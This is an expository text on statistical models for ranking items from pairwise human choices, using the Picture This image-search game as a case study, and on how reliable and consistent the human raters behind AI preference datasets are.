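### Allowing for unreliable raters

The basic Bradley–Terry model gives a careless rater's choices as much weight as anyone else's. Chen and colleagues' extension, Crowd-BT, adds a reliability $\eta_k$ for each rater $k$, the probability that the rater reports the true preference. The chance that this rater chooses $i$ over $j$ is

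$$\eta_k\,\sigma(s_i - s_j) + (1 - \eta_k)\,\sigma(s_j - s_i)$$

If item $i$ has a 75% chance of winning, a rater with a reliability of 0.9 chooses it 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70% of the time. As with weighted votes on labels, raters who click at random (reliability 0.5) have no effect on the result, and the model reverses the choices of raters who are usually wrong. Like the Dawid–Skene algorithm, the software alternates between two estimates, here the scores and the raters' reliability.

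The choices alone can't show which raters usually pick the worse item. If every score changes sign and every reliability $\eta$ becomes $1 - \eta$, the formula gives the same probabilities. Chen and colleagues therefore start by assuming that everyone is reliable. In a simulation where raters were right two-thirds of the time on average, Crowd-BT put 87% of pairs in the correct order, compared with 80% for the basic model. When raters were right only a third of the time, it produced the reversed ranking and got 11% of pairs right. Using five pairs with known answers to first estimate each rater's reliability raised this to 90%.

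The gain on real data was much smaller. In this test, 624 crowdworkers compared passages from 491 documents and said which was harder to read, giving 12,728 comparisons. Crowd-BT ordered 69.8% of pairs correctly at its best setting, against 68.2% for the basic model. The raters were mostly good, so there was little carelessness to correct, and none had made more than 40 comparisons, so there was little data for detecting it. Taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting the basic model gave 66.9% at the same setting, probably because voting discards the difference between a narrow win and a unanimous one.

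*Who can we trust?* takes a similar approach to panels of language models, estimating how reliable each model's comparisons are.

### Choosing which pairs to compare

Fifteen web pages make 105 pairs, and 100 pages make 4,950, but most of these comparisons are unnecessary if raters' preferences are consistent. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C, and Carterette and colleagues found that this held for over 99% of sets of three pages. A sorting algorithm can use this to skip comparisons. Once a rater has marked a page "Bad", the system can also assume that every acceptable page beats it. Together, these steps reduced the comparisons needed for 15 pages from 105 to about 40.

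Sorting works less well when choices are noisy, because one mistaken choice can put an item in the wrong part of the ranking. Another approach chooses the pairs whose results are hardest to predict. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information a comparison gives about the score gap is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance that one item wins. An even match gives 0.25 and a 90–10 match gives 0.09, so the even match is almost three times as informative. Picture This used a simple version of this approach. In about two-thirds of rounds it showed pictures with similar records so far, and in the rest it chose pictures at random.

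The best pair to compare also depends on who is available to judge it. Chen and colleagues' system picks the combination of pair and rater expected to change its estimates most. A setting controls how much weight learning about raters gets, as well as learning about items. In a simulation, ignoring learning about raters gave fast early progress, but accuracy later fell because too many comparisons went to bad raters. *Bayesian Decision Process for Cost-Efficient Dynamic Ranking via Crowdsourcing* (Chen, Jiao and Lin, 2016) treats the same problem as dividing a fixed budget.

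On the reading-difficulty data, Chen, Bennett and colleagues report reaching 90% of the best accuracy with 3% of the labels, or fewer than 400 comparisons. The best accuracy was about 70%, so the system reached about 63%. Random guessing would have got 50%, so the system achieved roughly two-thirds of the possible improvement over guessing, which is still a good result for so few comparisons.

Close pairs also matter less for the overall order. If the top two of 50 pictures swap places, few searchers will notice. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) found that language models were most inconsistent on texts that people had rated almost equal, and that a model's inconsistency was a poor predictor of how accurately it ranked the texts.

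### When no single scale fits

Suppose three raters rank three chatbot answers. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A. Each rater is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. Since every answer wins half of its comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same score and predicts an even split for each pair, although every pair actually splits two to one.

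One person's preferences can form a cycle too, if the person judges A against B on accuracy, B against C on tone, and C against A on length. Feng and colleagues suspected that language models change their criteria in this way. They had a model write down its criteria once for each question and then use them for every pair, which reduced violations of a consistent order by 11%.

A few cycles don't prove that the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, because noise can also produce them. If three items are equally good and a rater compares each pair once, the choices form a cycle a quarter of the time. Even in the example where A beats C 90% of the time, the choices form a cycle 11% of the time. A cycle that persists after many comparisons of each pair is evidence against a single scale.

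A count of inconsistent pairwise judgements can overstate how often preferences form cycles, because it may include verdicts that changed only when the answers swapped places. Feng and colleagues had language models compare six answers to each question, judging every pair in both orders, and counted how many of the 30 judgements would have to change to fit a single ranking, with ties allowed. When the answers were similar, Gemini 2.5 Pro's judgements needed an average of 4.1 changes. Its verdicts on an average of 3.75 pairs depended on the order of the answers, and each of those pairs needs at least one change, so only about 0.3 of the 4.1 changes came from conflicts between different pairs. Human raters' judgements needed 6.5 changes, of which about 1.5 came from such conflicts. The researchers gave the two orders of each pair to different people, so even these conflicts don't necessarily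 mean that any one person had cyclic preferences.

Ties make the count harder to interpret. *TrustJudge* (2025) treats it as inconsistent to call A equal to B and B equal to C but A better than C. *Pair Difficulty Matters* finds that most language-model violations are of this kind and argues that they can be reasonable. A rater who can't detect small differences may see none between A and B or between B and C, yet still notice the larger one between A and C.

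If a group's preferences are cyclic, the ranking can depend on which comparisons a researcher collects. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in three of four comparisons. With all the results, the three items tie. If the researcher never compares A with C, the model ranks A first and predicts that it will beat C 90% of the time, although the true rate is 25%. If the missing comparisons are between A and B, B ranks first, and if they are between B and C, C ranks first.

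## Can the choices of one crowd predict those of another?

A ranking usually fits the choices that produced it better than it fits new ones, so predicting other people's choices is a fairer test. Bennett and colleagues ran this test on Picture This, which Microsoft hosted on Live Search Club, a website where people played games for prizes.

Microsoft already had records of which pictures searchers clicked on. A click comes from the person who typed the query, which is an advantage over any game. But searchers can't click on pictures that the engine never shows them, and those who find what they want may look at it on the results page without clicking. Microsoft could collect clicks on other pictures by moving them up the page, but bad ones might annoy searchers. A bad picture does less harm in a game, where the player picks another one.

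### Rules and defences

Picture This paired strangers at random and showed both players the same query and the same pictures, in different orders. Each player chose the picture they thought best matched the query. The first round had three pictures. If the players agreed, each earned one point for every picture on the screen, and the next round had one more picture, up to nine. If they disagreed, they earned nothing and the next round had one fewer, down to two. A game ended after two minutes or at 100 points. Signed-in players could exchange their points for T-shirts, music, software and computer hardware.

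The prizes gave people a reason to cheat. *How to buy market share in search … or not* describes people using bots to complete games on Live Search Club and win prizes to sell on eBay. Bennett and colleagues mention whole discussion boards about cheating at the site's games.

Random pairing made it hard for two conspirators to play together, though someone who started several bots at once might get two of them paired. Shuffling the pictures made it useless for players to agree to click on the first one. It also kept a general preference for one position, such as the top left corner, from favouring any particular picture.

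Random clicking was harder to prevent. Two bots clicking at random on $k$ pictures agree once in every $k$ rounds and earn $k$ points each time, so they average one point per round however many pictures they see. People earn more than that per round, but bots can play many more rounds in two minutes. The site therefore made players solve occasional puzzles that are difficult for software, and ran a bot detector on their actions. The game also included check queries for which a person had confirmed that one picture was obviously the best. A wrong choice flagged the player as a possible cheat. The paper doesn't report how many players the checks caught, or whether the researchers removed those players' choices from the data.

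Players could also choose "no good image", but they earned no points for agreeing on it, so a pair couldn't score by choosing it every round. The rule also discouraged honest use, because someone who saw four bad pictures could score only by choosing one of them. Players chose "no good image" less than 1% of the time. Most of the candidates may have been acceptable, since they came from the search engine's top 50 results. But when a player settled for the least bad picture, that choice counted as ranking it above the virtual "neutral" picture. The rankings are therefore more reliable for comparing pictures than for judging whether a picture is good.

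### Two crowds on two servers

The study covered 34 days of play on 427 queries. Microsoft ran the game on two servers and permanently assigned each signed-in player to one. The researchers computed rankings from players' choices on one server (the training server) and tested them on the choices made on the other (the test server). The servers shared no data, and the software that selected pictures for each round learned separately on the two servers.

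Players made about 5.2 million choices, split almost evenly between the servers. The study counts each choice as a preference for the chosen picture over every alternative, which gives about 18 million preferences. But the search results changed during the study, so the average query had 94 pictures. With the neutral picture, that makes almost 4,500 possible pairs per query, and the training server collected fewer than five preferences per pair.

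Human partners agreed in 49% of rounds on the training server and 50% on the test server. Players had 3.53 options on average, so the researchers put chance agreement at 1/3.53, or 28%. Correcting for chance gives

$$\frac{0.49 - 0.28}{1 - 0.28} = 0.29$$

Players therefore achieved about 29% of the possible improvement over random clicking.

That figure is hard to interpret. About two-thirds of rounds used pictures chosen for their similar records, which should have made agreement less common. The rules also pushed the agreement rate towards 50%, because pairs of players who agreed easily were shown more pictures until they started to disagree. And 28% is too low an estimate of chance agreement. If half the rounds had two pictures and half had five, the average would be 3.5, but random clickers would agree 35% of the time. The players' improvement over chance would then be only 22% of the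 maximum.

### Three ways to score a picture

The simplest of the study's three models, the frequency model, scores a picture by how often it wins:

$$\frac{\text{times chosen} + 1}{\text{times shown} + 2}$$

The model gives a picture that players chose 30 times out of 98 a score of 31/100, regardless of which pictures it appeared with. If four of the best pictures keep appearing together, each wins about a quarter of those rounds, and the same is true of four mediocre pictures. Players' choices can show the difference between the two groups only in rounds that mix them.

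The pairwise model is the Bradley–Terry model, which accounts for which pictures each winner beat. The researchers added a penalty that keeps every score close to zero unless there is strong evidence for a score further from it.

Stern, Herbrich and Graepel (2006), in *Bayesian Pattern Ranking for Move Prediction in the Game of Go*, developed the remaining model to predict the moves of expert Go players. A Go player picks one of the legal moves, much as a Picture This player picks one of the pictures on the screen. The Go model stores an estimate $\mu$ of each picture's score and a variance $\sigma^2$ that measures how uncertain the estimate is. As in Thurstone's model, a player's impression of each picture varies around the true score, here with variance $\beta^2$. After each choice, the model revises its estimates for the pictures on the screen. The chance that picture $i$ beats picture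 $j$ is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_i - \mu_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2 + 2\beta^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a point. (Bennett and colleagues print $\beta^2$ in place of $2\beta^2$, apparently a slip, since the impressions of both pictures vary.) They set $\beta^2$ to 0.25. If one picture's estimate is 0.5 higher than another's, its chance of winning is 62% when both variances are at their starting value of 1, and 74% once both have fallen to 0.05.

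The Go model treats a click as one choice from the whole set, so it avoids the exaggeration caused by splitting it into independent pairs. The model could also allow for some players being more discerning than others, but the researchers didn't use that feature.

### What the rankings predicted

The researchers tested how well each model predicted which picture players on the test server chose, using only rounds in which two human partners agreed. For comparison, they also predicted that players would choose whichever picture Microsoft's search engine ranked highest. The table gives each model's errors as a fraction of the search engine's errors.

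| Model | Trained on agreed rounds | Trained on all rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 0.371 | 0.350 |
| Pairwise | 0.345 | 0.334 |
| Go | 0.341 | 0.333 |

The best models made about a third as many errors as the search engine. The paper doesn't report the search engine's own error rate, so the models' accuracy is unknown. Their error rate would be about 20% if the search engine's was 60%, but about 10% if it was 30%. The researchers also didn't test a ranking from other players on the test server, which would have shown how much accuracy the models lost by using a different crowd.

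The Go model was barely better than the pairwise model, so treating each click as one choice made little difference to which picture the model predicted. Bennett and colleagues suggest it might matter more for estimating probabilities.

### Why disagreements helped

Every model made 2% to 6% fewer errors when it learned from all the rounds, even though the test contained only agreed ones.

When players choose among three or more pictures, the rounds in which they disagree still contain information about which picture is more popular. Suppose 60% of players prefer picture A, 25% prefer B and 15% prefer C. In rounds where two players disagree, A gets 43% of the choices, B gets 34% and C gets 23%, which is the same order as among all players. With only two pictures, each disagreement gives one vote to each, so it shows only that opinion is divided.

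The full training set was also much larger. It had 2.6 million choices, compared with about 538,000 in the agreed set, where each pair of matching choices counted once. By the paper's totals, roughly 1.2 million of the 2.6 million came from rounds in which two people disagreed, and 350,000 came from people playing with robots. The rest were the matching choices, with both choices in each pair counted.

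The study's learning curve, which shows how errors fell as data accumulated, allows a rough comparison between agreed choices and choices of all kinds. In its first week, the training server collected about 658,000 choices of all kinds. Trained on these, the pairwise and Go models made about 0.40 times as many errors as the search engine. Trained on the smaller agreed set, they made about 0.34 times as many. An agreed choice was therefore more useful than an average one, partly because it represented two people's clicks. Discarding all the other choices still made the models less accurate overall.

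Four times as much data, collected over the full 34 days, reduced the relative error of the pairwise and Go models only from about 0.40 to 0.33. Bennett and colleagues conclude that someone building a dataset should cover more queries and collect fewer choices for each. They advise against using the frequency model with such a dataset because it fell further behind the others as the amount of data decreased. But even the first week provided about 1,500 choices per query, so these results don't show how well any of the models would do with 50.

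Even when a curve has nearly levelled off, some positions in the ranking may still be unreliable. A standard significance test at the 5% level needs about 260 judgements for a 90% chance of detecting a 60–40 preference, and about 6,600 for a 52–48 preference. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) did a similar calculation for Pick-a-Pic, a collection of people's choices between AI-generated images, and found that some comparisons would take very large numbers of judgements to settle. Picture This can place a good photograph of a microphone well above a bad one without establishing which of two good ones people prefer.

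### An easier test than it looks

Bennett and colleagues tested only on agreed choices because they took agreement as a sign that a choice was trustworthy. This restriction also removed many choices that a consensus ranking would get wrong. In the example with three pictures, a ranking with A at the top correctly predicts 60% of all choices but 81% of agreed ones. If the search engine puts B at the top, it correctly predicts 25% of all choices and 14% of agreed ones. The first ranking's error relative to the search engine's is 0.53 on all choices and 0.22 on agreed ones, although neither ranking has changed.

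The agreement rate limits how accurately any ranking could predict the full set of choices. If a share $p$ of players choose the most popular picture, and partners choose independently, both partners choose it in a share $p^2$ of rounds. So $p^2$ can't exceed the agreement rate. With 50% agreement, $p$ can average at most $\sqrt{0.5}$, or 71%. Even a perfect ranking would therefore mispredict at least 29% of the choices on the test server.

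Players on both servers also earned points for matching, so those who knew the popular choice had a reason to pick it. This could make the test easier to pass. If 60% of people on both servers prefer A to B and everyone picks the one they prefer, predicting A is right 60% of the time. If they all know that A is more popular and play for points, that prediction is right every time.

Separate servers did protect against one kind of false consensus. Players saw their partners' choices, and robots copied earlier players, so an arbitrary favourite could have become established on one server, but it was unlikely to become the favourite on the other as well. Separation did not protect against beliefs players already held when they joined, or against tips on a discussion board that players from both servers read.

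The two crowds also came from the same website. Two random halves of a newspaper's readership will usually predict each other's votes well, even if the readers vote very differently from the rest of the country. The researchers wanted judgements from people who resembled the search engine's users, but they didn't compare their players with those users, and people who play online games for prizes may well have different tastes.

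### Holding out people, queries or choices

Picture This held out people but used the same 427 queries in training and testing, so the result doesn't show that the method can rank pictures for a query nobody has played. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) took the 631 Pick-a-Pic users with the most comparisons, set aside 50 comparisons from each and trained on the rest. This tests whether a model has learned a particular person's taste, but not whether it can predict a stranger's.

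Learning individual tastes can also improve predictions of a consensus. *Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds* (2019) estimated both together, using data that included people's judgements of which arguments were more convincing. Modelling each made its predictions of the other more accurate. The Picture This models ignored who had made each choice, so they couldn't distinguish a group that consistently preferred the car for "jaguar" from random variation.

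In another kind of test, people judge what a model selects. Stability AI's *Pick-a-Pic* describes PickScore, a model that learned to score images from the choices of a web application's users. PickScore's selections won 71.4% of raters' comparisons with the image generator's ordinary output and 85.1% of those with images chosen by a program that predicts aesthetic appeal. This test shows whether people like a model's new selections, which can't be learned from how well it predicts existing clicks.

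None of these tests can detect a mistake that everyone makes. If players on both servers choose a handsome husky for the query "wolf", a ranking from one server will predict the other's choices even though a husky is not a wolf. When the question is only which picture most people prefer, accurate predictions of new people's choices are strong evidence that the ranking is right, provided that those people come from the intended audience and report what they actually like.

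### Comparing the crowd with editors

Microsoft's editors had already graded pictures for 60 of the queries on a five-point scale, so Bennett and colleagues could check the pairwise model against judgements made outside the game. Across the 27,299 pairs of pictures to which the editors had given different grades, the Kendall's tau between the model's order and the editors' was 0.67.

The tau of 0.67 could mean two things. Kendall's tau is normally the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so 0.67 would mean that the model and the editors agreed on about 84% of pairs. But the paper describes tau as the percentage of pairs in the correct order, which would make the agreement 67%. Random ordering would get 50%. In Carterette and colleagues' study of web pages, two people agreed on 75% to 77% of direct comparisons, so the game's ranking is either above that level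 or well below it. The comparison is rough because the Picture This check left out pairs with equal grades, which are probably the hardest to order.

Bennett and colleagues conclude that the game's ranking agreed with editorial judgement, but they don't report how often two editors agreed with each other. Where the ranking and the editors differed, Bennett and colleagues often preferred the ranking, mainly because the editors seemed to know too little about the subject. They call this evidence anecdotal, and they were assessing their own method. The check also excluded equal grades, so it can't confirm the finer distinctions that they count among the ranking's advantages.

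### What became of the data

*Picture This* (Bennett, Chickering and Mityagin, 2009), a paper accompanying a demonstration of the game, reported that the game had been open to the public for about a year and that researchers could use its preference data. No later published study seems to have used them. In 2020, Xie and colleagues wrote that preference judgements for image search had still not been studied thoroughly.

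Microsoft built its next large image-search dataset, *Clickture* (2014), from a year of clicks recorded by a commercial image search engine. The dataset had more than 212 million entries, but Microsoft later withdrew it to comply with its policies on keeping user data.

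## How consistent are the people who judge AI answers?

Picture This collected thousands of choices per query, so one player's mistake hardly mattered. Datasets for training chatbots have far fewer choices per pair of answers, often only one, so the reliability of each choice matters much more. Researchers can measure that reliability by checking whether different people agree, or whether the same person makes the same choice again.

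### Agreement in the early RLHF data

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes how OpenAI trained a model on people's comparisons of summaries. Raters agreed with one another on 72% of the comparisons in the training data. In a separate check that excluded comparisons where someone was indifferent, raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Agreement ranged from about 65% to about 85%, depending on the rater and how different the two summaries were.

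Ouyang and colleagues reported almost the same level of agreement in their work on GPT-3. The contractors who supplied the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, who had supplied none of it and hadn't taken the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. The test selected for the ability to spot harmful answers and sensitivity to the preferences of different groups, neither of which necessarily makes people agree more.

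Agreement is lower for Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, a public collection of about 169,000 comparisons of chatbot answers from 2022. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers and its raters agreed about 63% of the time. Wu also had 50 people judge pairs from this collection, and they matched the recorded choice only 56.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

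The tasks differ too much for these figures to rank the companies' raters. Raters can check a summary against the original text, but they often have nothing to check a chatbot's reply to an open-ended remark against. OpenAI's researchers also worked closely with their raters, whereas Wu's participants were strangers recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research volunteers.

### Converting agreement into accuracy

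Suppose that one of two answers really is better, and that two people each pick it with probability $p$, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}$$

If agreement is 63%, each person is right about 75.5% of the time. That rises to 84% at 73% agreement and 87% at 77% agreement. Wu estimates that 10% to 15% of the labels in Anthropic's data are wrong but doesn't show the calculation. By this formula, nearly a quarter of them would be wrong.

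The formula treats both people as equally accurate, which is doubtful when one is a researcher and the other a rater. If Anthropic's researchers were right 90% of the time, 63% agreement would mean the raters were right only 66% of the time. But the researchers may not be the better judges. In the summary data, researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, which implies that they were right 84% of the time. Raters agreed with them 77% of the time, so the raters would have to be right 90% of the time. The margins of error are wide enough that the two groups may have been equally accurate, but these figures don't justify treating the researchers' choices as gold labels.

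Comparisons also vary in difficulty, which makes the formula too optimistic. Suppose that everyone gets the clearest 26% of pairs right and guesses on the rest. Two people then agree on 26% + 37% = 63% of pairs, but each is right on only 63%, rather than the 75.5% the formula gives. If raters never do worse than chance on any pair and make their mistakes independently, 63% agreement means an average accuracy between 63% and 75.5%.

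The summary data give a rough idea of which end of such a range is closer to the truth. Where three raters had judged the same pair, taking the majority choice raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If every pair were equally hard, the formula predicts a rise to 78%. If each pair were either obvious or a pure guess, agreement would stay at 72%, because a majority of three guesses is no more accurate than one. The actual figure is much closer to 78%, so most disagreements in this data probably weren't the result of pure guessing.

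Two other assumptions are harder to check. The first is that raters make mistakes independently. If they share a habit, such as choosing the longer answer, they will agree even when the longer answer is worse, and the formula will overstate their accuracy. The second is that one answer in each pair is better, which may not be true. If 75.5% of people sincerely prefer one answer in each pair and 24.5% prefer the other, two people picked at random will agree 63% of the time without anyone making a mistake.

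### Agreement in newer datasets

More recent studies report similar raw agreement. In *TaP* (2025), which tests a way of generating preference data automatically, people who could choose either answer or a tie agreed on nearly 80% of a sample of 300 pairs. *RMB* (2024), which introduces a test set for reward models, reports 70% agreement on which answer was more helpful and 86% on which was less harmful. In both cases the raters were students working from lists of points to consider, so the gap probably comes from the question they were asked. It is easier to tell a refusal from an answer that helps with something dangerous than to tell a good explanation from a slightly better one.

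Letting raters declare a tie can lower the rate at which they agree by chance, which makes the same percentage of agreement more impressive. In *RideWay* (2026), two people compared 23 pairs of AI agents' work and agreed on 18 of them, or 78.3%. Their kappa was 0.66, which implies that chance agreement was only about 37%. When raters must choose between two answers and each side wins half the time, chance agreement is 50%, and agreement of 77.3% gives a kappa of only 0.55. The RideWay result is very uncertain because it comes from just 23 pairs, and the true rate of agreement could easily be as low as 60% or as high as 90%.

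Ties also account for much of the disagreement in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*. Its five raters had an alpha of 0.47 over all their verdicts, but the average kappa between pairs of raters was 0.68 when both picked a side. That corresponds to 84% raw agreement if the two sides won equally often. The researchers started with six raters and dropped the one who agreed least with the others. This makes the remaining group look more consistent, and the agreement figures can't show whether the sixth rater was careless or had different taste.

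A group's overall preferences can be very stable even when its members often disagree. *LLMAdBench* (2026) asked people to compare ways of placing advertisements in chatbot answers. The researchers repeatedly split the judgements into random halves and estimated the preferences from each half. The reliability between halves was 0.966 for unlabelled advertisements and 0.975 for labelled ones.

Averaging produces such figures from quite noisy individuals. If two raters' scores correlate at $r$, the average scores of two separate groups of $n$ raters correlate at

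$$\frac{nr}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

If the correlation between individual raters is only 0.2, the correlation between the averages of two groups of 100 raters is 0.96. The high reliability in LLMAdBench is therefore good evidence that another sample of similar people would give similar results, but not that one person's choice is a good guide to another's.

Few datasets have enough raters per item to benefit from this. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) is an exception, with 25 raters for each of 500 pairs of answers. Readers can therefore distinguish a 13–12 split from a unanimous vote, which they can't do when a dataset records only one choice per pair.

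### Asking the same person twice

Two people may disagree because they want different things, but that can't explain why one person changes their choice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026), ten people repeated their comparisons after three days and favoured the same answer 68% of the time. They were more consistent when their first preference was strong, but with only 46 strong preferences and 29 slight ones, that difference could have arisen by chance. The true overall rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 77%.

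These people could also answer "about the same". The study counted a repeat as consistent only if the person favoured the same answer again, so moving from "slightly better" to "about the same" counted as a failure, as did a complete reversal. In the main part of the study, 18% of judgements were ties. Someone who called ties that often and otherwise answered at random would have favoured the same answer again 41% of the time, so 68% is further above chance than a comparison with 50% suggests.

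The formula for two raters also works for one person on two occasions. Leaving ties aside, people who repeat 68% of their choices pick their own usual favourite about 80% of the time, if all the comparisons are equally hard for them. The researchers note that their reward model's accuracy on strong preferences, 72.8%, approached the 73.9% rate at which people repeated such preferences. But a model that always predicted a person's usual favourite could be right up to 85% of the time, because its predictions are checked against one noisy choice, while the repeat rate compares two. The reward model may therefore have had more room to improve than the researchers' comparison suggests.

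*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, November 2026) reached a more reassuring conclusion. Eight people rated the similarity of pairs of AI answers on a five-point scale. Each person saw three of the pairs again, in reversed order and at least 12 items later. The two ratings matched in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning. No rating moved by more than one point, and Qiu and colleagues describe the raters as highly stable.

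For overall similarity, 16 of 24 is 67%, almost the same as the 68% in the October study. The conclusions differ partly because Qiu and colleagues treated a one-point change as minor, while in the October study a one-point change from "slightly better" to "about the same" counted as inconsistent. But Qiu and colleagues' raters seem to have been steadier, because giving the same rating on a five-point scale is harder than favouring the same side. Someone who picked ratings at random would repeat them exactly 20% of the time and come within one point 52% of the time.

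The tasks probably explain much of the remaining difference, because similarity is a property of the two texts, whereas a preference also depends on what the person wants at that moment. The repeats also came within a session of about 40 items, not three days later, so people may have remembered some of their ratings. The study shows that raters can apply a scale consistently over a short time, but it provides little evidence about whether their preferences stay the same over a week.

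It also shows that people can be consistent with themselves while disagreeing with one another. The alpha between raters was 0.61 for form but only 0.33 for meaning, even though people repeated their exact rating most often when judging meaning. They may have had stable but different ideas of when two answers mean the same thing.

### Answers from people who have no preference

Some raters may change their choices because they had no preference to begin with. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should check whether raters' responses are preferences at all before working out how to combine them. They draw on decades of survey research. In 1964, Philip Converse reported that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave nearly random answers. They seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid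 looking ignorant. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

Ghafouri and colleagues rank raters' responses by how much information they contain about what people want. Non-attitudes contain none, and they recommend excluding them or giving them little weight. Constructed preferences contain some information, but people form them on the spot from whatever they happen to notice, so a different wording might have produced a different preference. For example, people respond differently to a treatment with a 90% survival rate than to one with a 10% death rate. Genuine preferences contain full information. They stay the same over time and across wordings, and they predict what people do. Ghafouri and colleagues treat measurement artefacts separately, such as a high score from someone who didn't read the answer, and these require a better task or better screening.

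Ghafouri and colleagues argue that existing models of noise don't fully account for inconsistent choices, because they don't distinguish a person who is torn between two good answers from one who has no view, or from one who is reacting to the wording. If someone picks answer A three times out of four, for example, the Bradley–Terry model treats that as a weak preference for A. They accept that training on it can be reasonable. The first two cases may matter less in training than a consistent reaction to wording, because choices with no consistent direction tend to cancel out over many examples.

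### How often it happens

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these responses in real data using PRISM, a collection of people's scores for chatbot answers. Among 683 candidates, they found 136 cases where one person had scored near-identical exchanges at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. The typical rater gave conflicting scores to more than half of their similar pairs.

Those figures overstate the inconsistency. The prompts were identical in 135 of the 136 cases, but the chatbot's answers were identical in only 65. Where the answers differed, the person may have scored them differently because one was better. Requiring the same prompt, answer and model left 44 cases, which are the best evidence in the study.

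The researchers sorted the 44 cases by hand. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, including one person's scores of 10, 50 and 100 for the same polite reply to "Hello". They classed 14 as constructed preferences, including one person's scores of 87 and then 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A reader could see that answer as balanced or as evasive. Four were artefacts, such as a score of 47 for an answer that only repeated the question, and one was a genuine but unsettled view.

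The study covers only 44 cases, all included because their scores conflicted. It doesn't report how many identical repeats received similar scores, so it can't show how often people are inconsistent. The percentages for each type also depend on the researchers' judgement of whether anyone could have a real preference about the exchange. For example, they classified all 18 conflicts over greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes, largely because they couldn't imagine anyone having a stable preference about it. The person who scored the greeting may have thought it was fine each time but not known what number to give it.

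For the second dataset, *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate how harmful each of 150 chatbot prompts was, from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for prompts with similar wording and found seven pairs, three of which they judged equivalent. On these three, a person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

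The pairs were only loosely matched. One supposedly equivalent pair consists of a question about which degrees are most common among senior executives at Goldman Sachs and a question about where its chief executive went to college. Another consists of a question about how a security researcher would look for weaknesses in an app without exploiting them, and a request for detailed steps to do so. A careful rater could reasonably find the second of these more worrying. One researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that others might disagree.

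PluriHarms reports 240 inconsistent ratings out of 673, but this count includes four pairs that the researchers expected people to rate differently. Only about 82 of the 240 came from the three equivalent pairs. For the other four, the more telling result is that 8% of ratings clearly went the wrong way. For example, one person gave 100 to a description of children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version.

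### Does dropping inconsistent raters change the verdict?

Ghafouri and colleagues' most striking claim is that removing inconsistent raters reverses the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. For this they used a different measure of inconsistency. They grouped the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated

$$\frac{\text{variance of a person's ratings within a theme}}{\text{variance expected for a random set of that person's ratings}}$$

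A ratio near 1 means a person's ratings vary as much within a theme as across all prompts, which the researchers take as a sign of weak or absent preferences. People with ratios below the median rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than people with ratios above it.

This measure can make careful readers look inconsistent. Li and colleagues designed the prompts to range from harmless to clearly harmful. Suppose a theme contains five prompts of increasing severity. Someone who rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 is distinguishing between them, while someone who rates all five 80 may be reacting only to the topic. The first person will usually have the higher ratio and so count as less consistent. The second also has a higher average rating, 80 against 50, so this difference in reading could produce the link between "consistency" and strictness even if everyone has a preference.

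To test how rater consistency affects verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took the majority view, with 50 as the cut-off for harmful. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half of raters changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11.

It isn't clear how these counts lead to 18.6%. Seventeen of 150 prompts is 11%. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7%, but 11 of those changes came from dropping the consistent raters. Seventeen changes would be about 18.6% if the simulation had used only about 91 prompts, but the paper doesn't mention this. Dropping either half of the raters would probably change some results, because Li and colleagues chose almost two-thirds of the prompts from the middle of the harm range, where opinion is often almost evenly split. The effect of inconsistency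 is unknown without a comparison that drops a random half of the raters. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether filtering raters this way would produce a better reward model.

Their practical advice, which doesn't depend on any of these estimates, is to show each rater 5% to 8% of their items again, preferably in another session. For 10,000 judgements at $0.50 each, repeating 5% would add $250 to a cost of $5,000. They suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which would be enough to estimate consistency across a whole dataset but not to rank individual raters. With 20 repeats, a rater whose true consistency rate is 68% could easily score anywhere from 50% to 85%, and someone clicking at random between two answers would average 50%.

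### When people don't notice that their choice has changed

Wu tested raters by secretly reversing their choices, a method taken from experiments on choice blindness. In the original version, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter then handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. They noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time.

In Wu's version, 50 people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers from Anthropic's data. After some choices, they saw one answer alone on a new page and were asked to explain why it was better. In four of the 20 comparisons, this was the answer they had rejected, shown under the words "You selected this response as the better one." People objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 people objected to none.

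In one case, a participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet. The participant praised that answer as specific and accurate.

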